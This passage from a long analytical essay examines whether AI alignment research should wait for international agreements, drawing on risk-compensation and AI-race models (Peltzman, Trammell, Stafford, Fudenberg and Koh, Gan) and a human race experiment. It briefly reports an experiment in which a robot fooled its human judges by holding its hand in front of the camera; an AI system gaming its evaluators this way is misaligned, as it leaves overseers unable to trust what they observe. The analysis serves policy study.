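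Nielsen's observation also weakens his charge against alignment researchers at the big companies. If others would readily have done the same work, no single one of those researchers can have brought dangerous AI much closer.

Withholding research could matter more when it is years ahead of the market. Christiano's main critic pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. If a few researchers had held back in 2017, they might have caused a real delay. But they would have had to foresee which of their ideas would sell, and even after ChatGPT's release Christiano and his critic disagreed about how much RLHF had helped to sell it. Such a delay would be harder to cause now that companies pay for alignment research themselves and AI agents can find some alignment methods,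 as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

### A field that nobody directs

The last objection applies even if alignment and capability are separable. Alignment research and treaty negotiation are done by different people, so pausing the research would not bring a treaty closer. Nor does anyone have the authority to make a company in California, a university in Beijing and a foreign ministry do their work in a set order.

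This is mostly right about people who are already trained, though some skills carry over. Negotiators need ways to check what a rival's AI is doing, and engineers have to invent them. Students can also still choose either field, and funders can redirect money when grants end. Suppose a charity pays for 100 alignment researchers and 20 people who work on verification. If it moves 20 posts from alignment to verification, it cuts its alignment staff by a fifth and doubles its verification staff. That doesn't set an order for the whole field, but it may change which of the two is ready first.

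The mirror-life scientists relied partly on funders, whom they asked to announce that they would not support research that aims to create mirror bacteria. Funders can easily refuse an applicant who states that aim, but refusing is much harder when the application is for mirror proteins. The scientists admit in Think Global Health that their warning did not settle which research should still be funded. Funders of AI safety have a further problem, because large AI companies do not need their grants. These funders have the most influence over work that companies neglect.

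Publishers have less power, since a researcher can post a rejected paper online the same day. Companies' decisions about secrecy probably matter more. Drago argues that Google gave up profit when it published the transformer, the design used in models such as ChatGPT. A company could also follow the earlier proposal to publish alignment methods and keep capabilities private, without waiting for a law or treaty.

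Drago also thinks talented people can change the direction of AI, because so few people advance the frontier. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta. But he adds that Meta reportedly raised the offer by $500 million and the researcher accepted. Scarcity gives such people influence, but it also makes companies willing to pay very large sums to overcome their scruples.

Governments can do more than private funders because they can act as customers. Drago notes that the Apollo programme gave makers of integrated circuits a stable early market. Equipment for checking on a rival's AI has few natural buyers, so a government that promised to buy it could make it available years sooner. Governments can also act before a technology exists, and the United Nations University urges them to set policy well before mirror life is feasible. Rival states may still refuse to sign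 an early agreement, but they could have the means of verification ready for when they change their minds.

### Three meanings of “impractical”

People who call it impractical to set an order between agreements and alignment may mean that nobody can enforce a strict one. If so, they are almost certainly right. To delay alignment research until a treaty was agreed, somebody would have to stop every company, university and government from working on obedient AI, including those that stood to gain most from continuing in secret.

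People who say no such order can be imposed may instead mean that nobody can shift the emphasis between alignment and agreements. That is much harder to believe. Governments and investors sped up the development of renewable energy, and biologists abandoned plans to create mirror bacteria. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no financial return. None of these people controlled a whole field, but they still changed which work happened early.

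Or they may mean that a shift would take too much away from other work, which depends on the work that loses people. If the charity takes its 20 posts from work on making chatbots more agreeable, companies will probably do that work anyway, so little would be lost. If it takes them from research on hidden deception, hardly anyone may be left studying a serious danger. The charity could avoid that loss by paying for the verification posts with new money. The only question then would be whether it could have spent that money better elsewhere.

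## Whether safer AI leads a single developer to take more risk

The case for moving effort from alignment to agreements depends partly on what a developer would do with safer AI. The two developers in the opening case responded to safer AI by running systems they had been afraid to deploy. Each had a rival, and competition can change how a developer responds, but a developer with no rivals might do the same. Economists have studied since the 1970s whether drivers take more risk when driving becomes safer. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell worked out when a developer's extra risk-taking would cancel or outweigh the benefit of making AI safer.

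### Peltzman and the safer car

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the results in 1975. He was most confident in his finding that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did.

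Peltzman assumed that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) explains his reasoning in terms of driving intensity, which includes speeding, following other cars closely and taking chances at intersections. A driver who switches to a car that protects him better in a crash runs less risk of injury at any given speed, so driving more intensely adds less to his risk. He may drive as before and keep all the extra safety, speed up a little, or speed up so much that he is more likely to be hurt than he was in the old car. The theory allows all of these outcomes, so only evidence can show which is common.

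Peltzman's own evidence has held up poorly. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) judged his conclusions unwarranted and pointed to data he had not considered, which suggested that the safety standards had reduced deaths. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, Peltzman accepted criticisms of how he had used his data. Seat belts did save lives, although more reckless driving and more deaths among people outside the car offset part of the gain.

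Even that partial offset is hard to find in later studies of seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts saves fewer lives than the US road safety agency had estimated, but they found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, 5% to 9% fewer people died in vehicles. More reckless driving should have killed more pedestrians and cyclists, but in most of the calculations it did not. (When the three researchers gave populous states more weight, they did find such a rise in states that had toughened an existing law.)

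Winston and colleagues studied individual drivers instead of state totals, using data on 1,307 people in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with airbags, and about as many to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. But they had no data on speed. Their original sample also contained only 32 accidents with even a possible injury, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

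### Stock-car racing

Changes in driving are hard to isolate on ordinary roads because weather, traffic and laws vary. Stock-car races are much more uniform. The cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory and the drivers are all highly skilled, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015).

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR race records from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Accidents increased, but total injuries still fell (Insurance Journal, *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007), so the recklessness cancelled only part of the safety gain. Sobel illustrates the effect by asking how people would drive if metal daggers stuck out of their steering wheels. They would probably drive more carefully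 than they do now.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule that made race drivers wear head-and-neck restraints. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but there were more accidents per race and more danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the restraints didn't protect.

Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to trade added safety for speed, because going slightly faster can win a race. Most people have weaker reasons to take more risk when they are better protected. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports an experiment in which people stood nearer to somebody wearing a mask, but not near enough to cancel the protection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, who concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others. It depends on whether people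 notice the safety measure, what effect they think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have.

An AI company is high on all four factors. It knows which safety methods it has adopted and measures how well they work. It can earn more by releasing a more capable system, and it decides when to do so. A commuter, by contrast, may not know that his car has a stronger windshield. The mild results for ordinary drivers therefore offer little reassurance about AI companies.

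### Trammell's model

In Trammell's model, people outside a company do an amount of safety work S, and the company then chooses C, which combines how capable its AI is and how widely the company deploys it. Trammell assumes the company does no safety work of its own, to set aside the separate problem of crowding out, in which a company cuts its own safety budget when outsiders do more.

The AI either causes a catastrophe that nobody survives or does no harm at all. The chance of survival is

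P = e^(−C/S)

so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. C = 0 does not mean having no AI. It means the highest level of capability that carries no risk of catastrophe, where P is 1.

The company's payoff is C + k if all goes well and 0 after a catastrophe. C is measured by how much the company values the improvement. k is what the company thinks it already has to lose, namely how much more it values a world with only harmless AI than a catastrophe. Most people would say k is positive. It is zero for somebody who thinks life without more powerful AI is as bad as extinction, and negative for somebody who thinks it is worse.

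The company chooses C to make its expected payoff as large as possible:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The derivative with respect to C is

e^(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S)

This is positive while C + k is less than S and negative once C + k is greater, so the company does best to stop where the two are equal. It chooses C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. Putting that choice back into the formula for survival gives

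P = e^(k/S − 1)

If k is zero, P is about 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the company offsets every improvement by taking more risk. If k is negative, safety work raises the chance of survival. If k is positive, which is the usual case, P starts at 100% because the company takes no risk at first. Once S exceeds k, every further improvement in safety lowers the chance of survival.

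Suppose k is 1. At S = 2 the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety work then doubles to S = 4, the company chooses C = 3 and survival falls to 47%.

The company is acting rationally. It stops adding capability when one more unit would raise its payoff and lower its chance of survival by the same proportion. Doubling S halves the damage that each unit does to survival, so the company adds capability until C + k has doubled too. Because k stays at 1, C has to more than double, and here it triples. Trammell compares safety work to a technology that makes carrots cheaper to grow. A shopper may respond by buying more carrots and fewer potatoes, and the company likewise chooses more capability and a lower chance of survival. This is Peltzman's account of driving intensity, applied to AI.

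The company has gained by its own standards, since its expected payoff has risen from 1.21 to 1.89. Anyone with exactly the same benefits and preferences would agree, but people who care more about survival or get less of the profit would not.

### Adding a cap

Trammell briefly suggests policies that raise S and cap C, but he does not calculate the effect of a cap. The figures below extend his model to an agreement that limits C to 1, with k still equal to 1.

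| Safety work S | Capability chosen without a cap | Survival without a cap | Survival with C capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Under the agreement, the same safety work that lowered survival from 61% to 47% raises it to 78%. The company's expected payoff also rises, from 1.21 to 1.56, though it would prefer the 1.89 it could get by breaking the agreement.

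The cap also leaves the company no worse off when S is 2, because the company would choose C = 1 anyway. Once S reaches 4, the cap leaves it about a third of a unit worse off. This is a numerical example of the earlier argument for reaching agreements while developers are still afraid.

The cap only helps if it is lower than the level the company would otherwise choose. If it were 2 instead of 1, the company would raise C to 2 when S reached 4, and survival would stay at 61%. A tighter cap could also replace the safety work. Limiting C to 0.5 while S is still 2 gives the same 78% chance of survival, but with half the capability. Safety work lets the parties have more useful AI at the same risk, which might make them more willing to sign.

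An agreement could limit risk instead of capability. If it required at least a 61% chance of survival, the company could double C whenever S doubled, so safety work would increase capability without improving the chance of survival. That may be acceptable if the permitted risk is very low. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses a proposal of this kind from the AI Futures Project, which would limit each company to, for example, 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors.

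Without safety research, the most capable system in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the company's computing power. Under Gan's plan, the company does only safety research at first, then develops AI at the usual pace. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if the company develops AI at full speed from the start. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years.

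These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If the improvement is much smaller than Gan assumes, the company cannot stay below the limit without falling further behind schedule than the plan allows. A cap on capability would not require that estimate, but it would require a way to measure capability. Trammell's C cannot serve as that measure, because he defines C by how much the company values it.

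### Other formulas

Trammell's result might depend on the formula he chose for survival. He says it also holds if the chance of survival is S/(C + S), but that formula makes the result implausibly strong. With k = 1, the company takes no risk until S passes 1. After that, every increase in C raises its expected payoff, however large C already is, so the company keeps increasing C and the chance of survival falls towards zero.

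A formula he mentions in reply to a reader, 1 − C²/S, behaves better, with capability doing little damage at first and more later on. Safety work still backfires, but only slightly. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leads the company to raise C from about 0.55 to 0.87, and survival falls from 85% to 81%.

In all of the formulas, safety work protects very capable systems at least as much as modest ones. That doesn't have to be true. Suppose that S is 2 and researchers find a method that raises the chance of survival at C = 1 from 61% to 78% but does nothing for more capable systems. The company would stay at C = 1, because its payoff there would be 1.56 and no riskier choice would give it more than about 1.21. People would benefit as much as they would from the cap, but without needing an agreement. Trammell therefore advises safety researchers, other things being equal, to favour methods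 that protect the systems companies were going to deploy anyway. But other things may not be equal, because the most capable systems also need the most protection.

### When more capability stops being useful

The company in the basic model always wants more capability if it can have it safely, but in real products extra capability is useful only up to a point. A pilot who ignored safety completely might save his passengers a few minutes and a little money, so airlines have almost nothing to gain by taking more risk when flying becomes safer.

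Suppose that raising C above some level M would bring the company no benefit, even if the extra capability were perfectly safe. The company then compensates for extra safety only while S is between k and M + k. Below that range it takes no risk, and above it the company already has all the capability it wants. If k is 1 and M is 3, survival falls to 47% at S = 4, as before, but recovers to 69% at S = 8.

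The history of flying fits this pattern. Hardly anyone would have flown in aeroplanes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so there would have been few crashes. Better safety persuaded people to fly, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer. Trammell thinks a similar difference may explain why risk compensation seems stronger in stock-car racing than on ordinary roads. Most commuters already drive about as fast as they want to, but a racing driver nearly always wants to go faster.

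### Delays and mistaken beliefs

Safety improves as soon as a company adopts a better method, but the company may take months or years to build and release something more dangerous. In the example with k = 1, survival rises from 61% to 78% in the meantime and only then falls to 47%. People could use that time to agree on a cap. The delay also makes risk compensation easy to miss. If a company's plans haven't changed a month after a researcher publishes a safety method, the researcher has learned very little about the method's eventual effect.

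Companies may also overestimate how safe their systems are. If a company always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as actually has, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival then falls from 22% at S = 2 to 17% at S = 4. Overconfidence makes the company much more dangerous but does not change the direction of the effect.

Correcting such a mistake can greatly improve the chance of survival. If tests convinced this company that S was really 2, it would reduce C from 3 to 1, and survival would rise from 22% to 61% even though the AI was no safer. Unlike better safety methods, such tests don't reduce the risk of adding capability. They can still backfire if they show a company that its system is safer than it feared.

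Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work could create a false sense of security. A method might make a system look aligned without making it so. In one early experiment, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A method might also work well on today's systems but fail on later ones, after people have become less cautious. For this reason, they suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not use existing techniques to restrain its chatbot Sydney, which did little harm and alerted many people to the problem.

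### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues cite risk compensation when they explain the "dangerous valley" from the opening section, but their argument concerns a single finished system. Even a selfish developer will not deploy a very badly aligned system. The valley is the range of alignment levels at which deployment is worth the risk for the developer but not for society.

Trammell's payoffs can show how wide the valley might be. Take a system with C = 1 and a developer with k = 1. Keeping the system switched off is worth 1 to the developer, and deploying it is worth 2 if all goes well, so the developer deploys once the chance of survival passes 50%. Now suppose the public has more to lose, with k = 10. For the public, keeping the system off is worth 10 and deploying it successfully is worth 11, so deployment makes sense only when the chance of survival passes about 91%. A new alignment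 method that raised the chance from 40% to 80% would be a great technical success, but it would lead the developer to deploy a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the method, the developer would have kept the system off and there would have been no risk.

Guest and colleagues propose bringing the developer's threshold closer to society's. Regulators could license risky systems and refuse those that are not safe enough, which in this example would mean requiring 91%. The profit-sharing promises mentioned earlier would also reduce what developers stand to gain from taking the risk. Alignment research could continue under these measures, since the valley is dangerous only if somebody deploys the system while it is there. But regulators could also approve a system that is still in the valley if they feel pressure to accept it merely because it has improved.

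The two arguments differ on whether enough alignment work eventually makes deployment good for everyone. It does in the argument about one finished system, but in Trammell's basic model the company never reaches that point, because it responds to each improvement in alignment by choosing a more capable system.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, reach a bleaker conclusion using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from higher up is worse. They argue that AI safety measures may likewise postpone the first serious failure until AI is more powerful. Their argument applies even if the developer does not respond to the extra safety by taking more risk.

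Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI will fail sooner or later. They defend it on the grounds that safety measures rely on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety needs precise control while destruction does not. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can make ever more powerful AI safe forever, but people don't have to keep making it more powerful. If they had to stop at a certain level, safety measures could do no harm and might prevent some, just as chalk might save the climber a broken ankle if she had to stop at four feet.

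### Whether developers are holding back

One of Trammell's readers objected that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and that AI companies were not showing any and might well never do so. In the model, a company without restraint has reached M, so all further safety work raises the chance of survival.

Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought there was a good chance that fear would hold companies back once AI offered something close to utopia at a large risk of disaster. In the model, this means M rises. With k = 1, S = 8 and M = 3, the company has all the capability it can use, and more safety work helps. If new discoveries raise M to 100, the company moves to C = 7 and stops there for fear of disaster. From then on, it responds to any improvement in safety by adding capability, and survival starts to fall again.

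It is hard to tell how close companies were to that point by late 2026, because outsiders cannot observe k or M and have to judge from companies' decisions. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra suggests little restraint, but the company's filters and reported slowdown suggest some. If a company dropped its filters or shortened its testing soon after adopting a better alignment method, that would be good evidence of risk compensation and a reason for having a cap in place before the next improvement.

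## Whether safer AI makes rivals race faster

A developer with no competitors has reason to stop adding capability once the extra danger outweighs the extra benefit. With a rival, more capability also improves the developer's chance of winning, and holding back no longer keeps the developer safe, because the rival may cause the disaster instead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model in which companies neglect safety to improve their chances of winning, which encourages their competitors to do the same. This explains why races are dangerous, but not whether they speed up when safety becomes easier to achieve.

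### A contest between two companies

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, each company chooses how much risk to accept in exchange for performance. Higher performance brings a bigger reward if there is no disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but each company may use the gain to build a more powerful system.

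Two formulas from Jensen and colleagues are enough to show how the whole gain can vanish. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 1, and ignore the cost of computing power. A company with performance p, facing a rival with performance q, wins with probability p/(p + q). Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, which would cost each company 1. The odds that it doesn't are A/p to 1, where A measures the quality of the safety methods that both companies use. If each company chooses the performance that suits it best, given what the other is doing, both end up at

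p = A/3

The odds of avoiding disaster are then 3 to 1, whatever A is. If better methods double A, both companies double their performance. Neither becomes more likely to win, and the chance of disaster is still 25%. In this example, all of the risk comes from the rivalry, because performance is useful only for beating a rival. A company without one would build the weakest and safest system it could.

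The gain reappears once more performance becomes prohibitively expensive, a point that Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Suppose that in the example neither company can go beyond a performance of 4:

| Quality of safety methods (A) | Performance each company wants | Performance each company reaches | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
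| 24 | 8 | 4 | 14% |
| 48 | 16 | 4 | 8% |

As with the limit in Trammell's model, better safety methods always reduce risk once companies have reached the boundary. They are least reliable when companies are somewhat careful and still have room to speed up. (The boundary may also move. Trager and colleagues leave out the possibility that a safety breakthrough encourages researchers to develop more powerful technology.)

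In the example, better safety methods are useless at first, but they never do harm. In Trager and colleagues' own model, total risk can rise, but only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. They consider this highly unlikely in practice. Their work therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that competition can cancel the benefit of alignment research than to the claim that the research makes disaster more likely.

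### Two hostile states

Three of the same researchers, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found a stronger effect in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up a level in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, at level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster for both states, such as an unintended nuclear war. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without any danger.

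A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −e, where e is what Stafford and colleagues call the enmity between the two. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so even bitter enemies would rather lose than share a disaster. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would have little reason to cut corners to build it first, while Russia would have much more.

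In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. The states' choices depend on the same risk for the most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20%, both states can avoid the most powerful version by waiting and, if the laggard catches up, using only the weaker one. If it is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

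In the model with these numbers, making the most powerful version safer can raise the overall risk. When that version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster at each use, neither state uses it, so the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If safety research cuts the 25% to 15%, both states use it, and the overall risk rises to about 16%. Even if the research made the most powerful version almost as safe as the weaker one, the overall risk would be about 5%, still slightly higher than at the start.

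Stafford and colleagues note that the major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might lead governments to deploy them while the risk is still large.

The result depends on the rivals already holding back. The model sometimes allows several stable patterns of behaviour, and Stafford and colleagues always assume that the states settle on the safest, but real states might not. If the rivals were already using the most powerful version, the same research would reduce the risk.

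In the model, more hostility between rivals never makes the race safer. But very hostile rivals are more likely to be using the most dangerous version of AI already, so safety research is more likely to help them. It is most likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals. People who want agreements before alignment usually have the United States and China in mind. If those two are very hostile, the model gives less reason to worry that alignment research will backfire than it would for a milder rivalry.

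A close race can also be safer than one in which a hostile state is somewhat behind. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, but a hostile one that still has a chance may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the risk substantially. Like Trammell, they see a case for work that makes only less powerful systems safer. Both suggestions are hard to follow with general-purpose AI, because work that makes today's model safer may also make the next one usable.

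### When danger is what holds companies back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the closest formal statement of the worry about alignment. They ask when companies that care only about profit will hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, whether companies can do this depends on the level of danger.

Two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research, which neither company controls, steadily raises the safe level of capability at a speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading company stays at or below the safe level. Above it, a disaster may end both companies' profits at any moment. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

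Take the simplest case, in which disasters arrive at the same rate λ however far above the safe level the leader is. Fudenberg and Koh find two thresholds:

λ = (1 − g)(α − β) and λ = (1 − g)α

Below the lower threshold, the companies race at full speed and cannot sustain an arrangement to keep pace with safety. Above the higher threshold, that arrangement is stable, while racing forever is not. Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

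The lower threshold is the extra growth in profits that each company gets when both race instead of pacing. If disasters are rarer than that, the two companies do better even jointly by racing, so they have no reason to negotiate a slowdown. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more, because it falls behind its rival as well as missing the extra growth, which is why the higher threshold contains α alone.

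Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so that the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 1.2, two companies that start level at the safe limit can pace along it and never have a disaster. If somebody then makes systems above the safe level much less dangerous, so that λ falls to 0.4, the companies race, because the danger was the only thing making restraint worthwhile, as it was for the two developers in the opening case. Nobody has made a mistake or become more reckless. The chance of a disaster is 33% after one unit of time and 70% after three, and it approaches certainty if they keep racing.

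But alignment research might instead increase g, and this has the opposite effect. With the same α and β:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Companies cannot sustain pacing if λ is below | Racing forever is not stable if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At λ = 0.4, companies that could only race when g was 0.5 would be able to pace if g rose to 0.9, because a company gives up very little by staying within the safe level when that level rises quickly.

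In this model, the effect of alignment research depends on what it improves. A method that lets people reliably control more capable systems raises the safe level, and if such methods keep coming faster, pacing becomes easier. If a method only makes disaster less likely once companies have gone beyond what they can control, it lowers λ and may start a race. Much real work probably does some of both. A better monitor, for example, might make some systems safe and others only less dangerous. A single breakthrough could also help if companies had got far ahead of safety. The leader may see no point in waiting when safety is far behind, but it might pause if the breakthrough brought safety close enough to catch up soon.

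Between the two thresholds, both companies would do better by pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss is enough to keep a company racing if it cares only about profit. As in Carlsmith's stag hunt, each company mostly needs a reason to believe that the other will slow down too, and an agreement could give it one.

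Each would also need to know what the other was doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, some time after building it. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before anyone responds, so pacing between the thresholds lasts only if the delay between building and deployment is short. Making AI less dangerous shortens the delay companies can tolerate. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, cutting λ from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the longest tolerable delay by about 86%. In this range, safer AI does not rule out an agreement, but it makes quick verification much more important. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators track their internal systems.

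The modelled companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. Companies that also cared about everyone else would hold back more readily, so a fall in λ would be less likely to tempt them to race faster.

### Three companies and a common rule

None of these models gives a realistic estimate of how large the effect might be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts one for three companies, covering the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a company that goes more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous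 level.

A disaster at any of the three companies destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no disaster, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

When the companies race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule instead sets the same share for every company, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. This rule is close to a halt, since it allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Progress continues mainly because the companies' total computing power doubles every six months. A rule that could delay the companies by no more than a year would cut the risk only to 47%.

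A racing company will accept another month of delay only if the safety gain is 33 times as large as the common rule requires. Part of the difference arises because the company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Most of it arises because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

Gan also makes safety cheaper, by supposing that the same safety research produces more knowledge:

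| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old speed | Risk after they speed up | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main case | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

The companies race faster when safety becomes cheaper, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in safety, but the rest remains even with no agreement. This is good evidence that risk compensation can be partial. If the numbers are roughly right, alignment research makes a race much safer, though a common rule would make it safer still.

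The companies in Gan's model don't slow down just because AI is more dangerous, either. When he makes safety research only three-quarters as productive, they put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk rises to 89%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can avoid the danger completely by waiting until safety catches up, but in Gan's, slowing down exposes them to danger for longer. If they learn too little in that time, the delay is hardly worth the lost chance of winning the prize. So we can't assume that companies will be careful because AI is dangerous.

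Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort. To show how much this might help, he makes every company in the model use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The companies respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

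A fall of 21 percentage points is still a large benefit. Gan criticizes the accord for missing a much larger one. He does not estimate how well the accord's audits and oversight would work.

In Gan's model, one company achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. Publishing capability research works better. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace. This is almost the reverse of the earlier proposal to publish alignment methods and keep capabilities private. Publishing capability research would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the calculation, and to any group that wanted to misuse them.

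Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and he sets the importance of arriving early so that racing companies choose to use half their computing power for capability research. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller difference. He also fixes each company's safety effort, so companies cannot reduce it in response to better methods.

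The danger in his model is losing control of AI, and that danger ends when the companies reach the final level of capability. He does not count what the companies, or the governments behind them, might then do to one another with AI that obeys them. Neither the 6% nor the 75% includes the harm in the opening case.

### People in an artificial race

Companies in these models calculate their best choices perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each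 further round might be the last.

Whoever had gone furthest won a prize, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For someone who chose Unsafe every time, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that a test of participants' attitudes to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing the effect of making safety easier, and it gives no sign that people took more risks when Unsafe development was less dangerous. Participants in every group chose Unsafe often, so there may have been little room for a lower risk to increase it. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but after the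 first round the difference was not statistically significant.

They then looked for other patterns and found that participants who had fallen behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, which fits Stafford and colleagues' account of desperate laggards. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, however. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

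The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This suggests that people respond partly to what a rival is doing, which is a reason to let rivals see each other's restraint. But the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hit everyone. Nobody knows whether people would be more or less careful in a race where the danger is shared.

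### Cheaper safety or just racing

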